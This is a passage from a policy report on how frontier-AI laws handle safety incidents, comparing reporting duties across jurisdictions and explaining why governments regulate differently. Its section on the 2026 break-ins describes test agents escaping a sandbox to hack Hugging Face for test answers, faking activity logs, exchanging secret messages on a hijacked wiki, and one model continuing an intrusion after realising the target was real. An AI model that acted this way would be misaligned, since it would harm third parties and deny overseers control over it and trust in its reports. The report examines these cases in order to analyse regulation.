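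No law in force requires the company to have safeguards ready before it starts training. The EU comes closest, because its security duty applies from the first day of training. New York will require a disclosure statement before a company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A company that trains Model B in Texas could therefore wait to submit the statement until it was about to offer the model in New York.

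The rules on internal use depend heavily on what the company has promised. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Under SB 53, California can enforce such a pause only if the company's safety framework calls for one.

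Only China requires the company to get official approval before release, though the MONITOR Act would require federal approval in the United States. AB 1 would let California suspend a release, and its lower compute threshold would also cover Model A. AB 1's full duties would apply only if the company also spent $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Model B's training run alone would cost more than that at 2024 prices.

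### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

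Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models therefore assumed, at least at first, that the real companies were part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

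In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. After a fuller review, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. However, it found no attempt at concealment.

Meta disclosed a similar incident, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

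### Was a report due?

Suppose the same thing happens to Model B before its release. During a hacking test it reaches the internet, enters another company's servers and copies some data. Nobody is hurt, and the model's weights stay where they are.

| Rules | Report due? | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | |
| EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading; contested because the model is unreleased | AI Office, without undue delay; within 5 days under the Code of Practice |
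| California, SB 53 | No, according to state officials; arguable if the model deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| South Korea | Unsettled; only if the model qualifies for the safety duty | Science ministry |
| China | No, under the generative AI measures | – |
| Japan, 2025 Act | No, though officials could ask questions | – |
| United Kingdom | No frontier duty | – |
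| India | No frontier duty, but a hacked Indian company must report | National response agency, within 6 hours of noticing |
| **Enacted, not yet applicable** | | |
| New York and Illinois | The same doubt as in California | State authorities, within 72 hours |
| **Proposed** | | |
| California, AB 1 | Yes | The state, within 24 hours |
| Japan, November draft | Probably not | – |
| **Vetoed** | | |
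| California, SB 1047 | Probably | Attorney General, within 72 hours |

The California, New York and Illinois laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require serious harm, which did not happen here. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

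When Arnold and Llerena applied this wording to OpenAI's case in July, they thought deception was arguable, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published some evidence. Their investigation found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests probably does not apply.

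Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining requirement, an increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, since a break-in with limited losses falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as routes to such harm, and OpenAI's agents did both. A court could reasonably find that this showed an increased risk.

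State officials have taken the opposite view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the METR and Redwood report came out. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it leaves open whether faked logs count as deception.

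Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify under SB 53. Its models used a connection that was already open and, by the company's account, concealed nothing, so the incidents don't meet the deception requirement. California would not require a report if Model B behaved like Anthropic's models, but might if it behaved like OpenAI's. It would not require a report about Model A in either case, because SB 53 only encourages reports about models below the compute threshold.

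California might still learn of the break-in from the company's confidential summaries of its risk assessments, which cover internal use of its models. But the law doesn't define internal use, so a company could argue that a test doesn't count. And the company only has to summarise the assessments it makes.

The EU's wording on harm is much broader. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and sets no minimum loss. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the research exemption probably rules out a report on an unreleased model. The Commission disagrees, and its reading is better for a model on its way to market, like Model B.

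OpenAI's reports do little to settle what the law requires, because a company can report out of caution. The company notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in and also filed a report about agents that had occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed the wiki report or under which provision. TNW pointed out that nothing had been stolen and nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was not obvious that any deadline applied.

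The Code also has a gap for near misses, which signatories report only as background to a serious incident. If the company cut Model B's connection after the model reached the internet but before it entered anyone's servers, the company probably wouldn't have to report this to the AI Office, even though the test environment had failed in the same way.

SB 1047 would have applied more readily to the break-in than SB 53 does, because it covered failed controls and unrequested autonomous behaviour without requiring proof of deception. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered OpenAI's case. He is probably right, though the Attorney General would still have had to show that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

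Outside the EU and the United States, the rules may not apply to Model B, mainly because it is not yet a public service. China's measures do not cover it for that reason, and Japan's draft probably does not either. South Korea's duty could apply before release, but only if the ministry decides that the model qualifies.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. If each law had been in force and had covered these incidents, Anthropic would have had to report them by 27 July in New York, 29 July in the EU and 8 August in California. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Anthropic does not mention reporting to a regulator in its account.

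All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't look may never have to report. Anthropic found its January incident seven months after it happened. Küsters, drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, writes that the company's monitoring missed its agents' shared message board for about two months, until an unrelated outage exposed it. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered the occupation of the German wiki.

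New York's rule partly addresses this problem, because a company that ignores clear warning signs could miss the deadline before it has confirmed an incident. The EU's Code goes further by requiring signatories to search for incidents, including in media reports, social media posts and incident databases.

### What one set of documents can cover

The company needs to do much of the technical work only once. If it tests whether Model B can help someone make a pathogen, it can use the results in its EU risk assessment and in its California and New York transparency reports. A test by Britain's institute might also count as outside evaluation in the EU, because the Code calls for evaluators who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. China's filing needs separate tests, since most of its questions concern prohibited content.

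The company could also use one safety framework in both California and New York, which require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. It could use the same framework in Illinois from 2028.

The company could also write one framework to the EU's more detailed standard and publish it in California, but every extra commitment would then become enforceable under SB 53. So a cautious lawyer would probably recommend a shorter document for California, even if the company followed the same procedures everywhere.

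Under the Code, the company's first incident report must cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident. California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. The company could copy nearly all of that from its EU report, but it would still have to file in California.

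Like New York and Illinois, California can accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, but not with foreign ones, so a report to the EU cannot replace one to California. Under SB 53, federal guidance can qualify as well as federal law, so the Commerce Department could set up a common reporting system without waiting for Congress. But the federal rules would not have to require that any information be shared with California, so the state could end up with less than it gets now.

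Regulators could also pass reports to one another. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but does not list foreign regulators as recipients.

### Proposals for mutual recognition

The most ambitious proposal came from Anthropic, which told Japan's working group that one evaluation and one report should be valid in every participating country. The group's draft does not adopt this proposal.

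The EU has tried to coordinate incident reporting for high-risk uses of AI. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) aimed to follow the OECD's common reporting framework wherever possible, but the guidance excludes the separate reports that developers of systemic-risk models must make. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said the industry should agree on reporting standards and promised its own disclosure framework. Microsoft has called for coordinated protocols for responding to serious incidents, according to Newsweek.

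It would be easier for governments to start by recognising each other's evaluations. A well-run test of Model B's hacking skills gives the same result in Tokyo as in Brussels, and each government can still decide how much risk to accept. Governments would need to agree on test methods and on who counts as an independent evaluator, and they might want to repeat some tests themselves.

Differing definitions of a reportable incident make it harder for governments to accept each other's incident reports. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders. If Japan relied on reports filed in California, it wouldn't learn of a break-in that California doesn't consider reportable, even if the hacked company was Japanese. If it relied on reports filed under the EU's Code, it would learn of most such break-ins within five days, provided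 the Commission's reading of the research exemption holds.

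## Why governments choose different rules

California rejected safety duties for frontier AI in 2024 and passed a disclosure law a year later. Japan passed a law without penalties in May 2025, and eighteen months later a government panel outlined binding duties. These changes help test explanations of why governments regulate differently, because a factor that stayed the same cannot by itself have caused a change. On the evidence so far, governments tend to act when the danger looks real and the proposed rule does not look too burdensome. Their legal institutions affect the form of a rule more than its strictness.

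### Where the developers are

A government with large AI companies in its territory has more to lose if they leave, but also more power over them, since it can inspect their offices and question their staff. Their presence could therefore make the government either more lenient or more willing to regulate.

The negotiations over the EU's AI Act are good evidence that governments prefer lenient rules when they have AI companies to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, start-ups that then hoped to compete near the frontier. The EU adopted binding duties anyway, perhaps because most of its members had no such company.

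In other jurisdictions, the presence of leading AI developers is a poor predictor of how strict the rules are. India has few developers near the frontier and places no binding duties on them. China has many and requires them to make a filing before a public launch. None of the leading American laboratories is based in Illinois or New York. Illinois went further than California by requiring audits, but New York's governor insisted on removing a ban on dangerous releases.

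### The wish to catch up

A government that thinks its country is behind in AI may avoid rules that could discourage investment. Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自民党) argued along these lines in *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), which aimed to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country through voluntary guidance and as little binding law as necessary. India's guidelines fit this explanation too.

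Governments that are behind in frontier AI do not always choose lighter rules. The EU is well behind the United States and China in frontier models, yet it has the strictest rules in force. In July 2026 the Japanese government admitted that Japan had fallen further behind and kept its aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country, but four months later it was planning penalties.

The two policies are easier to reconcile if the duties fall mainly on foreign companies. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported that the outline was apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Duties on a few American providers do little harm to a Japanese manufacturer, unless the providers respond by withholding their models. The wish to catch up therefore explains why governments avoid broad AI laws better than it explains why they avoid narrow ones for frontier models.

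### Legal tradition and institutions

Officials tend to use the tools they already have. The EU modelled much of the AI Act on its product safety law, and China reused a test from its rules on recommendation algorithms. Britain left AI to its existing regulators. Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, advice that companies usually follow although no law compels them. Under the 2026 draft, officials would still make requests and recommendations before ordering anything.

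Despite this tradition, some Japanese lawyers considered hard law early on. In February 2024, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, a group of lawyers and academics advising the ruling party, asked in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* whether frontier models needed legal regulation. They pointed out that the EU, the United States and China were moving towards it. Three of the five now sit on the seven-member working group that drafted the 2026 duties. Since the ruling party's advisers had already raised the idea, the government had a real alternative when it chose to pass the 2025 Act without penalties.

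Views on regulation within the Japanese government also vary more than the country's reputation suggests. In June 2026, Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues, all members of the government's Regulatory Reform Council, argued that modernising the rules for AI could mean creating new rules or tightening existing ones where the risk justified it.

### Company lobbying

Companies know more about their models than legislators do, and they can pay people to explain why a rule would not work. If lobbying decides the outcome, bills should lose the provisions that companies dislike most, as California's SB 53 did. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that amendments to the California and New York bills, some made at the last minute, removed powerful provisions on liability, transparency and financial remedies. It also described a nationwide effort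 by large AI companies to limit regulation. At the time, New York's bill seemed to have survived the lobbying better, but it lost its main safety duty within months.

However, the industry did not get everything it asked for. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*, Newsom signed SB 53 even though the trade associations CCIA and Chamber of Progress had called on him to veto it. Their own members were less hostile, with Meta calling the law "a positive step" and OpenAI welcoming a path towards harmonisation with federal rules.

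It is hard to tell how much lobbying achieves, since companies fight hardest against the rules that would cost them most, and a governor may dislike those rules for his own reasons. Counting submissions doesn't show whose comments changed the text. Japan's Cabinet Office, for example, received 4,557 comments on the 2025 interim report, 4,217 from individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. About a quarter of those organisations were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries.

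### Public opinion

If voters decided AI policy, governments would regulate more than they do. In August 2024, the month California's legislature passed SB 1047, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. The survey was national and asked about AI in general, so it doesn't show what Californians thought of SB 1047. The state's chamber of commerce polled people about the bill that year, but it told them that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, which made opposition more likely.

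Japan's figures have similar limits. The Cabinet Office justified the 2025 Act partly with KPMG's finding that 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, but that share was only about average among the 17 countries surveyed. KPMG surveyed 17,193 people, about 1,000 per country, in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

In another survey the government cited, 66% of 4,000 respondents, who could choose several answers, said they wanted stronger legal measures against the misuse of AI. Someone worried about fake videos could have agreed with either statement without wanting safety duties for model developers.

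The Japanese government responded to this unease with a law without penalties, so public opinion cannot have dictated the law's content. Public opinion may have had more effect on spending. According to 内閣府's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to expand the AI Safety Institute towards 200 people, the size of Britain's institute, because anxiety about AI safety was growing. The institute had 30 people at the time, and the ruling party proposed 60 as a first step.

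### Danger after incidents

An accident can quickly push a problem up the political agenda, especially if someone already has a proposal ready. If this explains AI policy, new rules should follow incidents and address similar incidents. California's bill AB 1 fits this explanation well, because it would make developers report the kind of break-in that happened in summer 2026. The stricter federal proposals also followed the break-ins.

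The break-ins do not explain South Korea's approach well. South Korea had heard the same news and already had a safety duty to build on, but in November its presidential committee on AI decided to clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. India has not added frontier duties either. The break-ins also cannot explain SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, because both came earlier.

### Copying earlier laws

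Copying another government's rules takes less work than drafting new ones, and companies would rather follow one set of rules than several. Scholars of regulation have studied this pull toward similar rules for decades because it contradicts an older fear that governments competing for business will weaken their rules in a race to the bottom. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel showed how California's strict limits on car emissions spread. Manufacturers wanted to sell cars in California, and other American governments adopted similar limits.

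The law professor Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. In her 2020 book of that name, she argues that EU rules spread when the market is too large to abandon and the EU has the ability and the will to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to meet one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe. Companies can spread the rules by following them worldwide, and other governments can spread them by copying them into law.

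Frontier models only partly fit these conditions. A developer can use one test for biological weapons in every market, but it can also withhold a model from Europe, as Meta has done. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung (2022) studied the draft AI Act and expected parts of it to spread through both routes. Alex Engler (2022) expected a more limited effect, because companies could adapt many AI systems to local rules. Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024) questioned whether the spread would serve the EU's aims, because the Act relies heavily on product safety law and governments that copied it might end up with weak protection for fundamental rights.

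South Korea is the clearest example of a government borrowing from the EU, but it chose the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Japan's draft of 18 November cited the EU's and California's laws as reasons to act, according to 日本時事新聞.

California provides some of the best evidence that rules spread through companies. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that most frontier developers other than Meta had signed the EU's Code of Practice. They had already agreed to write safety frameworks and model reports, though not to publish them in full, so SB 53 required less new work. The EU was only partly responsible for this, because the companies had made earlier promises at the Seoul summit.

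American states have another reason to copy one another. MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in California and New York could strengthen both against federal preemption. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 53 partly because it added to a precedent of states regulating AI.

However, having a law to copy is not enough to make a government adopt similar rules, so copying helps explain the content of rules more than their timing. The Japanese government's AI strategy team discussed foreign rules in a May 2024 paper, but the law Japan passed a year later put no special duties on frontier developers.

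### Pressure from the United States

Most frontier developers outside China are American, and the US government can threaten tariffs or restrict chip exports to protect them. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That month President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and rules that hurt American companies, and in August he also threatened to restrict chip exports.

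American pressure can influence how other governments regulate technology. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later. That November South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its digital rules, though its AI Basic Act still took effect two months later. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed a promised AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Later delays also involved a dispute over copyright, so American pressure was probably not the only reason.

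Complaints from European industry and practical problems with the rules explain the EU's 2026 amendments better than a wish to satisfy Washington does. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which also burden European banks, employers and manufacturers. They left alone the rules for general-purpose models, although most of the companies those rules affect are American. If the EU had mainly been trying to satisfy Washington, it should have weakened those rules first.

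Japan is also a poor fit, because it depends on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. US pressure may have weakened by the time of Japan's outline, since Trump had said he didn't mind guardrails and his task force was seeking outside audits.

### What changed in California and Japan

| | California, September 2024 to September 2025 | Japan, May 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
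| What stayed the same | Governor, bill's author, location of the main companies | Leading party, legal tradition, dependence on foreign models |
| Rules under discussion | From safety duties to disclosure | From voluntary guidance to duties for a few providers |
| Companies | Less opposed; Anthropic in favour | Some had refused to answer officials; Anthropic wanted binding rules |
| Politics | Trump took office; Congress failed to block state laws | A new prime minister |
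| Evidence of danger | More capable models, but no major incident | AI cyberattacks and the break-ins of summer 2026 |

The most obvious difference between the bill Newsom vetoed and SB 53, which he signed, is that SB 53 did not require companies to take reasonable care or undergo audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a narrower bill that satisfied some critics but not all. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of it codifies what major companies already claimed to do. Newsom also had a report from experts he had chosen, which made SB 53 easier to defend. The companies' location cannot explain the different decisions, because the companies had not moved.

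Politics had changed too. SB 1047 alarmed prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. By September 2025 a Republican president opposed state AI laws, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. CPO Magazine suggested that Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, might use SB 53 in a campaign. That gave him a reason to sign an AI safety law, though not necessarily a reason to prefer a weak one.

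The bill's content seems to explain the change best. New York's governor also accepted disclosure and rejected a safety duty, even though her state had no leading laboratory to lose and faced the same president. Lawfare likewise attributes SB 53's success partly to the earlier failure.

Japan's timing points more towards danger as an explanation. Concern was growing well before the break-ins. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), published in May, called for a shift from arguing about "more or less regulation" to "designing trust". That did not commit the party to penalties. In June, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government released a draft revision of its AI Basic Plan with the cyberattack risk from models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. But in the finished plan, dated 14 July in the Cabinet Office's translation,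 the government still promised only a review. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in two days later.

On 13 October the ruling party's new AI headquarters questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about AI cyberattacks. 日本時事新聞 reported that the headquarters' chair, Takuya Hirai, thought it extremely likely that attackers had used AI in recent cases. The working group first met on 28 October, and the state minister Akihisa Shiozaki told it that arguing only about tighter or looser regulation no longer worked, according to the same newspaper. Japanese politicians therefore got part of their information about the danger from a company that wanted binding rules, which is a form of lobbying even if the information was accurate.

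Companies' refusals to answer officials were probably important too, because they showed that the 2025 Act didn't work as intended. A dangerous incident by itself might have led only to new guidelines. The change of prime minister is a possible alternative explanation. Takaichi took office between the Act and the review, although the same party led both governments.

These comparisons have serious limits. Being home to the big laboratories may partly explain why California's law has no safety duty, but it cannot explain the change between 2024 and 2025. Several things changed at once in both California and Japan, so nobody can measure the effect of each. Newsom was never sent SB 1047 again, and he might have signed it in 2025 or vetoed SB 53 in 2024. Japan's duties are still only a proposal. The two cases are also not independent, because Japanese officials used California's law to argue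 for their own. Comparing them with governments that saw the same events and did little, such as India's, would reduce the bias that comes from looking only at places that changed course.

### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Companies often warn that they will leave, but moving is expensive and may not free them from the rules. The EU's rules apply to models on its market, so a developer that moved from Paris to Zurich would still have to comply to sell in France. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice and opened offices in Paris and Munich.

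Research on other industries shows that regulation can reduce business activity, though not always by much. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017) reviewed studies of environmental rules and found some negative effects on trade, jobs and where polluting industries put their factories, but these were small compared with other influences. The EU's data protection law seems to have had a larger effect on small software makers. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that new app launches fell by half.

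A frontier developer differs from a small app maker because its compliance costs are tiny compared with its spending on computing. It also needs electricity, chips, experienced researchers and customers, which a lenient law does not provide. The evidence from apps therefore supports exempting small firms, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would leave California over a disclosure law. A limit on research or a ban on certain models could still push the company to leave, because either would restrict its main business.

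The evidence that light rules attract companies is also weak. OpenAI opened its Tokyo office in April 2024, more than a year before Japan's AI Promotion Act. It opened one in Seoul in September 2025, after South Korea passed a law with safety duties. Both countries have many paying customers, which probably matters more than either law. Offices are an imperfect measure, since a company can sell from one country and train its models in another.

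There may also be a modest effect in the other direction. Brookings suggests that start-ups could adopt SB 53's practices voluntarily as customers and investors come to expect them. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible because a bank buying a model, for example, would want to know how the developer tested it.

### The race with China

American opponents of regulation often argue that rules would let China win the race for advanced AI. CPO Magazine describes the Trump administration's wish to loosen regulation in similar terms. This argument is weak against a requirement to publish a safety framework, which barely slows a developer, but stronger against a long suspension of training. If the United States suspended training and China did not, China could catch up, and Americans might face the same dangerous technology with less influence over how it was built.

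Supporters of safety duties also appeal to competition. They argue that requiring developers to protect model weights from theft helps the United States stay ahead, because an expensive lead is worth little if a Chinese intelligence service can copy the model. China's rules weaken the claim that binding law must cripple an industry. Chinese developers file hundreds of services a year with the state and still compete near the frontier, though the filing rules don't cover research.

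Chinese writers make the argument from China's side. The commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, for example, contrasted China with both Europe and the United States. Rivalry between China and the United States also affects other countries. In its second AI plan, Japan warned against depending too much on any one country or company. That is a reason to subsidise Japanese AI, and perhaps also to want legal powers over foreign developers.

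The best argument for talks between China and the United States is that neither can remove the danger alone, because an uncontrolled model or a stolen copy could do damage across borders. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control.

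A detailed agreement would ease each government's fear that restraining its own AI developers helps a rival country, but only if each could check what the other was training. Secret training runs are harder to detect than missile silos, and neither government has announced a way to inspect the other's laboratories.
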